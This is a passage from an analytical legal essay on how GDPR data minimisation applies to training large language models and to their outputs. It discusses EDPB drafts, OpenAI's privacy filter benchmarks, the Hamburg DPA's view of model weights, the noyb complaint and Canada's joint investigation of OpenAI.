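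Averages cause trouble here, as they did for films. If removing the forums costs three points on one test and nothing on the other 49, the average falls by 0.06 of a point. With a tolerance of 0.1, the forums count as unnecessary, even though some people depend on the ability that one test measures. The developer could then remove 20 such sources in turn, each within the tolerance by itself, and lower the average by 1.2 points if the losses add up. Two forums may also cover the same ground, so that the developer could do without either of them but not without both.

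The accountability rule requires developers to demonstrate that they comply, which they cannot do with an experiment that proves nothing. Applying the rule to each page would forbid nearly all training on web text, because no developer can show that a model of this size needs any one page. The EDPB does not go that far. A list of functions such as the one the CNIL requires narrows the problem, because uses outside the list no longer count towards U, but a function such as "summarising text" still covers every kind of text.

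The test works better on types of detail than on whole sources. A developer could train two small models, one on text with real telephone numbers and the other on the same text with invented numbers, and compare them on the functions it has listed. Equal scores would be much better evidence than the forum experiment, because there is also reason to expect them, since a model learns nothing about grammar, medicine or anybody else's number from the digits of a stranger's telephone number. Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, but they are cheap enough to train that a developer could run the comparison and an authority could ask for it.

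### What the EDPB expects developers to do

The EDPB's draft contains no formula for deciding which personal data is necessary. In paragraph 36, the EDPB accepts that limiting personal data during large-scale scraping is "a major challenge". It states that data minimisation does not prohibit training with large volumes of data, but does prohibit processing personal data that is not necessary, relevant or adequate. The developer should assess what data it needs before scraping begins.

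Paragraph 37 lists what the developer should do before collecting data. The developer should consider using synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real data, and define precise collection criteria. It should map and record the data it intends to collect. It should filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions or location data, if it can separate them from the rest. It should exclude types of website that by their nature hold such data or data about vulnerable people, such as social networks used mainly by children. It should also exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping through a login, a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid.

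Under paragraph 38, the developer should use pattern filters during and after collection to remove details with a recognisable format, such as social security and telephone numbers. Where feasible, it should replace some or all real data with synthetic data, and anonymise personal data or at least pseudonymise it by replacing names with codes.

The collection criteria probably matter most. The draft contrasts targeted scraping, in which the developer limits the software to certain addresses, languages or topics, with untargeted scraping, in which the software follows every link it finds. A developer that scrapes without criteria has limited knowledge of the data it holds, so it can hardly show that it needs that data. Paragraph 52 adds that narrowing the criteria, "rather than scraping a wide part of the internet", may be crucial to the necessity condition for legitimate interests. Here the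 EDPB comes closest to objecting to how developers built the first large language models. But it says only that narrower criteria "may" be crucial, and a developer with a purpose as wide as the CNIL allows could argue that it needs a wide part of the internet.

Excluding sites whose owners oppose scraping has little to do with necessity, because an owner's objection doesn't make a page less useful for training. It respects the owner's wishes and indirectly protects what people expect when they post there, but a person mentioned in a newsletter has no say over the newsletter's robots.txt file.

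Training on synthetic data can still depend on personal data at an earlier stage. If a developer trains a generator on real medical records and then trains a language model on the generator's output, the real records are used to train the generator, though not the language model. Staab and colleagues warn that a generator can memorise its training data, especially when the dataset is small, and that synthetic data by itself carries no formal guarantee of privacy. Inventing telephone numbers from a rule about how many digits they have avoids this risk because it doesn't use anyone's real number as input.

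Pseudonymisation works well for hospital tables but less well for ordinary prose. If a text replaces a mayor's name with "Person 17" but still says that the mayor resigned over a swimming pool, readers can identify the mayor. Pseudonymised data also remains personal data under the GDPR, so the developer still needs to justify using it.

Pattern filters need the least computing power of these measures. Software can remove strings that look like telephone numbers by searching for, say, a zero followed by ten digits, with or without spaces. It will also remove some serial numbers, and it will miss telephone numbers written out in words. It cannot find names, because names have no fixed format.

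### Masking names and numbers

Developers use a second, smaller AI model to search the training text for personal details that have no fixed format and mask them. "Call Ben Morgan on 123 456 7890" becomes "Call PERSON on PHONE". A language model trained on the masked sentence can still learn how people pass on a telephone number without learning Ben Morgan's number.

OpenAI released a masking model that anyone can download on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The filter reads the words on both sides of each token and assigns the token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means that the token is not personal. The others combine eight categories (names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers,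 web addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords) with four positions that mark where a detail begins and ends. The filter then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, which keeps it from masking only half of a telephone number. Users can set it to mask more or less.

de Bourcy and colleagues list preparing text for model training among the filter's intended uses. OpenAI uses a version of it in its own "privacy-preserving workflows", but in announcing the release did not specify whether these include training its language models.

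Recall is the share of personal details such a filter finds, and precision is the share of its masks that cover personal details. On a large set of artificial text in six languages, the filter had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 94 per cent. It did much worse in a harder test, also on artificial text, which varied whether and where the surrounding words identified a detail. For example, "This is my home landline number" might come before the number, after it, or not at all. The table gives recall in that test.

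| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Telephone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Postal addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

The last column is a little unfair, since a person would also struggle to identify a bare string of digits. The result for postal addresses is harder to excuse, because the filter missed more than half of them even when the preceding words showed that an address would follow. The woman in the newsletter could not rely on the filter. Even a filter with good recall leaves a lot of personal data in a training set the size of the web. If a training set contains ten million private telephone numbers and the filter finds 91.9 per cent of them, 810,000 remain.

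In the same tests, recall fell to 67 per cent when the writer had spelled out digits as words and to 63 per cent when unusual spacing broke up the detail. Across languages, it ranged from 80 per cent in Hausa to 93 per cent in Portuguese. The filter also performed poorly when someone wrote early in a conversation that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may be more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data, which would leave people with uncommon names less protected.

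Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the released model on 32 datasets in 14 languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for telephone numbers, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. On medical questions, the filter found 82 per cent of the personal details, but only 32 per cent of its masks were correct. The 32 per cent figure understates the filter's accuracy, because the dataset counts only details about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name is scored as an error.

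Uppala's worst results came from names in general text, where the filter scored 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Some low scores are to be expected, because many names in such text belong to public figures, whom the filter is designed to ignore, but that does not explain why it scored 0.40 on the English version of the same test. In the developers' own tests on text full of private details, the filter found 86 per cent of them in Arabic and 89 per cent in Russian. With non-Latin scripts, the filter probably works much better on text that resembles a form or a customer's message than on ordinary prose, which makes up most web text.

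All these scores depend on the test labels correctly identifying which details are personal. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two widely used test sets under a single written definition. In one of them, from the same family as the set on which OpenAI reported its 98 per cent, the relabelling rejected between 59 and 86 per cent of the positive examples in five categories, including passport and credit card numbers. One rejected example was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the set counts as containing a passport number although nothing in it suggests a passport. Two other AI models judged a sample of these disputes and agreed with the new labels about 70 per cent of the time. A difference of a few points between two filters may therefore reflect only how the test was labelled.

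Masking can also remove too much. OpenAI illustrates its filter with a business email in which the software masks the writer's name and telephone number, but also a product's launch date. The launch date identifies no private person, so masking it withholds a fact from a language model trained on the email without protecting anyone's privacy.

Much personal information contains nothing for a filter to mask. "The vicar's eldest daughter left the village after her arrest" has no name, number or address, but everyone in the village knows who it is about. The sentence is personal data because it identifies her indirectly, yet a filter that caught everything in OpenAI's eight categories would leave it untouched. The categories also omit health and religion, although the GDPR protects such data more strictly. de Bourcy and colleagues seem right to describe the filter as an aid to data minimisation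 and to caution against treating it as anonymisation or as a guarantee of compliance.

All these tests measure how well a filter finds personal details. To apply the necessity test, researchers would have to train one language model on masked text and another on the original, then measure what the first cannot do that the second can.

### The case for keeping more

CIPL (2025) makes the most developed argument that AI needs more personal data than a strict reading of data minimisation allows. CIPL, the policy think tank that asked regulators to adapt the principles to new technology, belongs to the law firm Hunton, and more than 85 member companies help fund it. These companies have an obvious interest in the conclusion, though that does not make the arguments wrong.

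CIPL agrees with the EDPB that data minimisation limits unnecessary data but does not cap the volume of data. It argues that a fair system may need more personal data. For example, a company that builds a hiring tool may need to know candidates' race and gender to check that the tool does not discriminate. CIPL cites a paper by the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, who take the view that processing large datasets to reduce harmful bias does not breach the principle. It also cites Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act, which requires sufficiently representative training data.

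Fairness can be a reason to collect more personal data. Biega and colleagues noted in 2020 that the word "adequate" may require a controller to process more data about under-represented groups. But this supports targeted collection rather than broad scraping. A hiring company that wants to test for bias needs a set of applications in which it knows each candidate's race and gender, and it can hold that set separately under tight control. A scrape of the web seldom records anyone's race reliably, and a larger scrape is not necessarily more representative, since it mostly adds more text by people who already write the most. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools, not to every general-purpose model.

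CIPL also argues that nobody can predict which data will prove relevant, because model development is exploratory and data that looks useless at first may later improve accuracy or security. It therefore wants regulators to apply data minimisation more flexibly in pre-training, and to let developers keep training data for longer to correct bias and set guardrails.

Accepted in full, this argument would abolish the necessity test for training, because any data might prove useful one day. It is also hard to reconcile with CIPL's own account of necessity, which allows processing only when the data is "essential, not merely useful". CIPL recommends that developers check how a smaller dataset affects results and whether the gains from more data level off. A developer that did this would be running the test with U and e, and would sometimes have to discard data. Uncertainty is a good reason to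 explore on a small sample first, but a much weaker reason to begin with everyone's data.

CIPL also reports a decision that shows data minimisation can be enforced when the purpose is clear. A pharmaceutical company asked the CNIL for permission to process the medical records of every active patient at the centres taking part in a prostate cancer study. Most of these patients did not have the disease, and the CNIL refused.

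Developers could make two arguments that CIPL's paper does not. The first is that a model needs personal data to learn language, because people's names follow rules of grammar and spelling and much of what people write is about other people. A model trained without any letters to landlords, for example, will write poor ones. This is a good reason to keep the letters, but not the landlords' real names and addresses, since the model would learn the same from invented ones. The second argument is that a model needs personal data about public figures to answer general questions, such as who the prime minister is. That purpose makes the prime minister's name and record necessary, but not her home address.

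The second argument is that a model must learn about private information to refuse to reveal it. A model must recognise a home address before it can decline to give one, but it can learn to do that from made-up addresses. OpenAI trained its filter to recognise personal details partly on artificial examples, though it also used public data and began with a model that had already learned from ordinary text. A model that has never seen a person's address also has much less need to refuse, unless it can look the address up.

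The reply to all four arguments is strongest for contact details, account numbers and similar data, which a developer can replace with invented ones with little effect on any listed function. It is weakest for stories about people's lives, where the personal part and the useful part are often the same words. The detail in a patient's account of her illness may teach a model a great deal, but it also identifies her. For that kind of text, a developer has to decide whether to keep the document at all, and the necessity test gives little guidance.

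Regulators can nevertheless find that a developer collected too much personal data, as the Canadian authorities did in the case of ChatGPT. They only need to identify a type of data that the purpose did not require and a practical way to leave it out. A developer that uses good selection criteria, removes duplicates and masks what it can will still train on some personal data that its filters missed, and it cannot easily remove that data from the finished model.

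## Whether the duty covers generated content, and how strict it is

Personal data that a developer's filters miss can leave traces in the model and reappear in its answers. The sceptic's second premise is that the duty to minimise covers those answers. European authorities have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data, but they disagree much less about its outputs.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

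The data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg argues in detail in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data. The argument starts from tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text. The sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes eight tokens, beginning with "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", in some contexts more often than "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort.

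The Hamburg DPA considers this a fact about the German language, not about Mia Müller. It compares tokens with things that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has treated as personal data, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike those, a word fragment does not lead to a particular person.

The Hamburg DPA concludes that a company that only stores a model on its server is not processing personal data. On this view, the principles in Article 5, including minimisation, do not apply to the model itself, and nobody can demand that a developer delete personal data from it. The DPA also concludes that a company may use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully without sharing responsibility for the breach.

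The argument from tokens would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, since no single letter reveals anything about Mia Müller. The file contains personal data because its letters stand in a particular order, and a model that has memorised a passage can reproduce that order. The Hamburg DPA is right that nobody can restore the whole training set from the weights, whereas anyone with the right key can restore an encrypted file. But the woman whose address appeared in the village newsletter is worried about one line of the training set.

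The Hamburg DPA has a better argument about effort. Under the CJEU's case law, a person is identifiable only by means that are lawful and do not take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extracting training data from a model takes expertise, and an attacker needs the training data to tell a memorised passage from an invented one. One research team spent only about $200 on 25 million queries, but it also had to compare the results with nine terabytes of text. Breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

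However, only a researcher needs to prove where an address came from. A stranger who asks for the woman's address can check it by going there. The Hamburg DPA also suggests that an output may match the training data by coincidence. This is plausible for a common phrase but not for a telephone number, because ten random digits have a one in ten billion chance of matching a given number.

The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, five months after the Hamburg paper. The Irish authority had asked for the opinion because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that it makes no difference if the information is encoded in a form that people cannot read. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

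- that somebody could extract personal data about that person directly from the model;
- that somebody could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The words "whether or not they meant to" weaken the Hamburg DPA's argument about effort, because a user can receive someone's address by accident, without attacking the model. The EDPB also says that some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice in order to mimic it. For other models, authorities may demand more testing of a public chatbot than of a tool that only employees can use. Passing tests against known attacks provides evidence only about those attacks. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may have breached the accountability rule.

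Other German and Swiss opinion is divided. BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection authority, stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a middle view that treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone using a given application is reasonably likely to type a prompt that draws the data out. The same weights could then contain personal data when used in a public chatbot but not when used in a program that only sorts invoices.

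The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) move some way towards VISCHER's view. The Board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and consulted on it until 30 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026). Following a recent CJEU judgment, the EDPB accepts that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. But an organisation that is likely to pass data on must also consider whether the recipients could identify people, so a developer that publishes its weights would have to consider everyone who might download them. A licence that forbids extraction would not help much, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal one. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, which would weaken the argument that extraction takes disproportionate effort.

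The draft also contains a useful test of where an answer comes from. A developer trains one model on the full training data and another on the same data with everything about one person removed, then asks both about her. If only the first model gives her address, the address came from her data, and that model isn't anonymous. If both give the same answer, it came from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. Nobody can retrain a large model for every person in its training set, but a developer could run the test on small models for a sample of people.

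For a model that recites private addresses, the EDPB has the stronger case. Its view gives the developer duties over the weights as well as the outputs. The sceptic's second premise does not depend on that view, though. The Hamburg DPA also holds that processing in an AI system, particularly its output, must comply with the GDPR, and that people can demand access to outputs about them and have those outputs corrected or erased.

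### When an output contains too much

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to postpone a meeting with a colleague. The assistant reads the colleague's calendar and drafts an email to six people, explaining that the colleague has a hospital appointment on Thursday. The email is accurate, but the recipients need only the new time, so it contains more personal data than its purpose requires.

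Deciding how much personal data is too much is harder when the user has asked for it. Article 5(1)(c) refers to the purposes of the processing, which the controller decides. If each request set the purpose instead, an answer that kept to the question could never contain too much. A private user acting for purely personal reasons is not subject to the GDPR, but a provider whose stated functions are drafting, translating and summarising cannot justify giving out a stranger's address by saying that a user asked for it.

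A memorised telephone number is the easiest case. If a chatbot gives a user Ben Morgan's number and the number is correct, the output does not breach the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d). It does breach the minimisation rule, unless the provider can name a purpose that requires the number. If Morgan is a plumber who advertises the number, a service that helps people find tradesmen has such a purpose. A filter that checks only the digits cannot distinguish a plumber's advertised number from a private person's number.

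If the chatbot invents the number, its answer is inaccurate about Morgan. If the number happens to belong to somebody else, that person will receive Morgan's calls.

Suppose a manager gives an AI assistant a month of an employee's messages and asks for a summary of her work. The messages mention tiredness, a headscarf and an appointment every third Tuesday, and the assistant adds, correctly, that she is probably having chemotherapy. Nothing about her was in the training data, so a model trained on D′ would produce the same inference, and the model could still be anonymous under the EDPB's test.

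The output is still personal data. In an EDPB example, the statement that green is a popular colour is not personal data, but an inference from it that a man called Connor likes green is personal data about him. The manager's case is more serious because the inference is about health, which Article 9 protects more strictly.

The accuracy rule does not help the employee because the inference is correct, but minimisation does because a summary of her work does not need a diagnosis. Cleaning the training data would not have helped, so the only option for the employer and the provider was to limit what the assistant read or wrote.

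The third case is real. On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third, and that he was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

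An invented crime can be personal data about the person accused of it, even though the event never happened. Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to erase or correct inaccurate personal data, which would make no sense if false statements about a person could not be personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB refers to personal data that is inaccurate because a model has inferred it statistically. In its web scraping draft, the EDPB adds that outputs containing personal data should comply with the accuracy principle.

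noyb based its complaint on accuracy alone. It could have added minimisation, because a false conviction is not relevant to any purpose OpenAI has stated, but the accuracy rule fits the facts better. The two rules matter more when it comes to the remedy. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about the man, to restrict processing of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. To teach the model correct facts about a private individual, OpenAI would probably have to train it on more of his personal data. Minimisation favours a model that declines to describe him. That would also satisfy the accuracy rule, since a refusal contains no false statement.

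The EDPB suggests in its web scraping draft that data minimisation and accuracy support each other, because a controller that holds less data can more easily keep it accurate. This holds for a stored dataset, but leaving the Norwegian man out of the training data might not have prevented the invented story about him.

According to noyb's website, the case was still pending one year and eight months after filing, with no ruling on whether an invented crime breaches the GDPR. The Irish authority now leads it, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handles sales and has no real say over the model. OpenAI has since released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web, and noyb accepts that this may make the answer less likely to recur.

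### Result or effort

Each of the three outputs contains data that the GDPR covers, so the sceptic's second premise is true. How much this helps the sceptic depends on how strict the duty is. Lawyers distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by noon breaches a duty of result by arriving at 1 p.m., even if traffic caused the delay. A surgeon usually has a duty of effort and does not breach it just because the patient fails to recover.

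The wording of Article 5(1)(c) suggests a duty of result. Personal data must be limited to what is necessary, and the clause has no exception for a controller that tried to comply. The next clause, on accuracy, requires "every reasonable step", which suggests the legislators would have used similar wording here if they had wanted a duty of effort. On this reading, a provider that answers a billion questions a day and outputs an unnecessary address in one answer per million commits 1,000 breaches daily.

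Other parts of the GDPR suggest that reasonable effort is enough. Article 25 takes cost and the state of the art into account, Recital 39 contains the word "reasonably", and "necessary" is a relative word. But the recital concerns whether the controller needs the data at all, and nobody needs the 1,000 addresses. The argument that effort is enough therefore rests mainly on Article 25.

The conflict is sharpest for special category data. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless a listed exception applies. In 2023 the CJEU held in a case about Meta that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Every large scrape of the web includes information about somebody's health. If Article 9 imposes a duty of result, it would make it unlawful to train almost any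 large language model on web text.

### The search-engine judgment

The EDPB resolves this difficulty by relying on an earlier CJEU judgment, *GC and Others* (case C-136/17, 24 September 2019). The case concerned search engines, which face the same difficulty because they index billions of pages written by other people, some of which discuss a person's health or religion. As the EDPB summarises it, the Court refused to exempt search engines from Article 9 but held that the prohibition binds the operator within his "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator is responsible for listing a page in the results of a search for a person's name and has to check the listing when that person asks, but it does not have to vet the web in advance.

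In paragraphs 67 to 77 of its web scraping draft, the EDPB accepts that the same reasoning could protect a developer whose training data includes special category data, such as a mention of the vicar's cancer in a scraped village newsletter. But it stresses that the judgment is not a general exemption, and the developer has to assess four conditions case by case.

1. The processing must have relevant similarities to a search engine's. The developer, like a search engine, collected other people's pages in bulk. The EDPB does not explain which similarities count, so this is the least predictable condition.
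2. The developer must process the sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to avoid it. A developer that wanted examples of local news meets this condition. One that scraped a cancer patients' forum to learn how patients write does not.
3. It must be difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the data includes special categories, and so to prevent their collection. That is true of a newsletter, which may contain anything, but hardly of a forum with an illness in its name.
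4. The developer must take measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

The fourth condition contains most of the work. The EDPB lists the minimum for each stage.

| Stage | What the developer or operator must do |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Define precise criteria, filter out special category data, and exclude types of site that by their nature contain sensitive data |
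| After collection | Delete special category data at once or as soon as anyone identifies it, including when a person makes a plausible request |
| During development | Prevent extraction, test the model against state-of-the-art privacy attacks, and apply output filters |
| In use | Monitor outputs constantly, and when sensitive data appears, act immediately by strengthening filters or restricting prompts or functions |

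In the longer term, the EDPB also wants operators to consider using machine unlearning to remove data from the model, if the technique becomes reliable enough.

This is largely a duty of effort. The EDPB expects some sensitive data to reach users despite the measures, and the operator complies by reacting when that happens. If a user receives the vicar's diagnosis, the operator has to block it from then on, and authorities would look at how quickly it did so and whether it had been monitoring outputs. But a developer must be able to show that its measures are effective, check them regularly, and add others if they fail. Because the measures must also keep up with the state of the art, a filter that is good enough today may not be in two years.

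The EDPB's reasoning covers only scraped data, so it would not apply to the manager's assistant, which inferred cancer from messages in a prompt. The employer there would need one of the ordinary exceptions in Article 9. The reasoning also covers only special categories, and the EDPB has not applied the same formula to ordinary data. Still, it would be odd if a developer had to guarantee that its model never outputs a stranger's telephone number but only had to make an effort to stop it outputting a stranger's diagnosis. A duty of effort is therefore probably the right reading of minimisation for outputs too, with more effort expected where the data is more sensitive.

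### The criticism that the duties ignore the limits

The National Law Review commentary welcomes the EDPB's candour about the limits of what developers can do, but objects that the Board then sets duties as if those limits did not exist. The Board requires precise criteria and filters before anyone can know what a scrape will contain. It also gives developers credit for output filters, which keep data out of the model's outputs but leave it in the weights.

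The commentary also doubts the analogy with search engines. The CJEU could be flexible because a search engine can always undo the harm to one person by removing a result, and that person can check that it is gone, but a developer cannot remove a person from a model. According to the commentary, this leaves only "a defensible record of diligence", and the EDPB should admit that it is setting a process standard. Whether the duty is a process standard matters because it determines what an authority can punish, what a claimant has to prove, and whether developers spend their money on paperwork or on collecting less data.

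Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. A developer can exclude a patient forum without knowing its contents, just as a customs officer can refuse a type of cargo without opening each crate. The commentary concedes that the law often deals with uncertainty through duties about process. The analogy with search engines is also closer than the commentary suggests. When a search engine removes a result for a woman's name, the page stays on the web and people can find it by other routes, so the search engine too controls access to the data without deleting it.

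The objection about checking is stronger. The woman can search for her own name and see whether the result has gone, but if she asks a chatbot about herself and it refuses, she learns only that it refused that question in those words. The analogy fails completely for models whose weights anyone can download, because the person running the model can leave out the filter. The developer of such a model has to do most of its work before release, and its limited ability to act afterwards is a reason to expect more of it at the start.

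The demand for a clearer label also seems right. Under a duty of effort, a single output is not automatically a breach, and a claimant has to show that the operator did too little, which is difficult without seeing the filters or test results. The accountability rule helps by requiring the controller to prove that its measures work. The EDPB could clarify the standard by stating what evidence of effectiveness it expects, such as the share of test prompts that draw out sensitive data.

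### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of amendments from November 2025, could change the definition of personal data and the rules for AI. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the part postponing deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that some pseudonymised data would fall outside the GDPR. The member states declined, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The outputs in the three cases would therefore remain personal data.

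The member states want to write AI into the GDPR. Their proposed Article 88 bis would let a controller rely on legitimate interests, without consent, to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. Many developers already rely on that ground, but its use for training is legally disputed. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that people would keep their right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position. noyb's *AI* (2026) condemns the text as a set of "massive loopholes" for AI.

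The change seems to matter less for minimisation than for whether a developer may train on personal data at all. Legitimate interests cover only necessary processing, so a developer would still have to show why it needs the data, and Article 5(1)(c) would apply as before.

Parliament has not settled its position. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political groups were still far apart in early October, and Rudl expects a decision in February 2027. Parliament, the member states and the Commission would then negotiate a final text and could change any part of it.

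The Commission's original proposal also included a new exception to Article 9 for AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data, and remove any they found. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs instead. If a version of that exception survives the negotiations, the GDPR itself would contain the kind of duty that the EDPB now derives from a judgment about search engines.

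## What regulators have decided in actual cases

Under a duty of effort, a regulator has to judge whether a particular company did enough to limit the personal data in its system. Regulators have seldom made that judgement about a general-purpose model. Several of their cases ended in promises from the company, and a court has annulled the best-known fine.

### The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT

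In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy regulator began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected and disclosed someone's personal data without consent. A month later it replaced that inquiry with a joint investigation by its own office and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

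The offices examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI refused to let them inspect its systems, citing security and confidentiality, so they relied on its written answers, interviews with its employees and their own tests of the chatbot. By the time they published their findings, OpenAI had retired both models.

OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law does not cover answers that people generate for their own private use. The offices replied that the private-use exemption protects individuals, and OpenAI is a company running a commercial service. The sceptic's second premise, that the duty covers outputs, therefore holds in Canada as well as in Europe.

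OpenAI gave several purposes for its data, including training models, improving its services and developing new ones. The Canadian offices treated these as a single purpose, developing and operating ChatGPT, and accepted it as appropriate. The CNIL would also want a list of functions. If the sceptic's first premise were right, nobody could call any data excessive for so broad a purpose. The Canadian offices did call data excessive, after asking whether OpenAI could have built an equally effective chatbot, at a comparable cost, with less intrusion into people's privacy. A regulator can ask that without knowing everything the chatbot is for.

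### Why the offices found that OpenAI had collected too much

OpenAI told the offices that its training set contained personal data only incidentally, because it had been looking for a large and varied body of text. They accepted that OpenAI had not exclusively sought personal data, but rejected the claim that its presence was incidental because there was so much of it. The training set ran to trillions of words, more than 99 per cent of them from publicly accessible web pages. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), added that whether the collection was incidental made no legal difference, since OpenAI had collected the data.

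The EDPB's web scraping draft uses the same word, letting a developer rely on the search-engine judgment only if it processes sensitive data incidentally, despite measures to avoid it. A European developer in OpenAI's position would probably fail that condition too, because OpenAI had taken few such measures. It had removed duplicates, pirated and harmful material, and adult sites. For GPT-4, it had also removed sites that exist to list people's details. It had kept social networks, sites aimed at children and probably discussion forums. The offices concluded that the data must have included medical details, political and religious beliefs, and information about children, some of it posted by people other than those it described.

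OpenAI replied that it had no less intrusive way to build a capable model. It argued that models learn how people really talk from informal exchanges, and that complete anonymisation would make them much less useful. But late in the investigation, it told the offices that it had since built a tool to mask identifying details before training, and had used it for all its current models. The offices reasoned that with "innovation and forethought" OpenAI could have trained the earlier models less intrusively too. They found the collection overbroad, in breach of all four laws.

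This reasoning relies on hindsight, because a tool that OpenAI built after training GPT-4 is weak evidence that it could have built one beforehand. The offices had a better argument about the list of sources, because OpenAI could have left out sites aimed at children without any new technology. Nobody measured how much worse the models would have been without those sites, so the offices never ran anything like the necessity calculation with U and e. They did not need to, because OpenAI had to justify the collection and had no such measurements.

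The reasoning could also discourage companies from improving their systems, if each new safeguard becomes evidence that the old system was unlawful. But in this case OpenAI benefited from the disclosure, because the same tool led the federal regulator to treat the breach as resolved.

### Users' conversations as training data

OpenAI also fine-tunes its models on some users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the offices found this use necessary and proportionate. OpenAI took only a small share of the conversations, separated them from users' accounts, ran a filter to remove identifiers, and told its reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal data. The filter did not remove opinions or descriptions, so a user's account of his sister's illness could remain in the data without her name, but the offices accepted the remaining risk.

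The chats were probably no less sensitive than the scraped pages, since people often tell a chatbot things they would never put on a public web page. The offices were more lenient about the chats because OpenAI had selected and cleaned them before training on them. That gives other developers a fairly practical idea of what a regulator may accept.

The offices still found that OpenAI had broken the rules on consent. It showed users a notice about training only once, when they opened an account. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also had to give up their chat history. OpenAI reported that by October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out, but the offices doubted that this reflected what users wanted.

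Since September 2023, Quebec has also required services with privacy settings to start with the most protective ones. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which allowed training on a user's chats, was on by default. OpenAI argued that the rule covers only the disclosure of data to outsiders. The CAI held that it also covers collection and use inside a company, and added that a model trained on chats might disclose them to other users anyway. It recommended that OpenAI turn the setting off by default.

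Quebec's rule closely resembles data protection by default in Article 25(2) of the GDPR. The CAI's finding is easy to enforce because anyone can check the switch on the settings page. But OpenAI's commitments to the four offices do not include changing that setting.

### Personal data in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, such as home addresses, even when it was available on the public web. It reported that this worked 98 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 100 per cent for GPT-4 in its own evaluation, but gave no corroborating evidence.

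The offices found that OpenAI was trying to block fewer kinds of personal data than the law protects. For example, it had no way of measuring whether the models disclosed opinions or rumours about people. A model could therefore score 100 per cent by refusing every request for a teacher's address, even if it repeated a rumour that she drinks to anyone who asked. A regulator that receives such a score needs to know which kinds of data the company counted.

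Three of the offices concluded that OpenAI needed express consent before ChatGPT disclosed a person's sensitive data, or data the person would not reasonably expect it to disclose. Getting that consent is almost impossible when outputs are unpredictable, because the company does not know in advance whom an answer will be about. The federal regulator did not insist on express consent and accepted that masking the training data, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, would reduce the risk enough.

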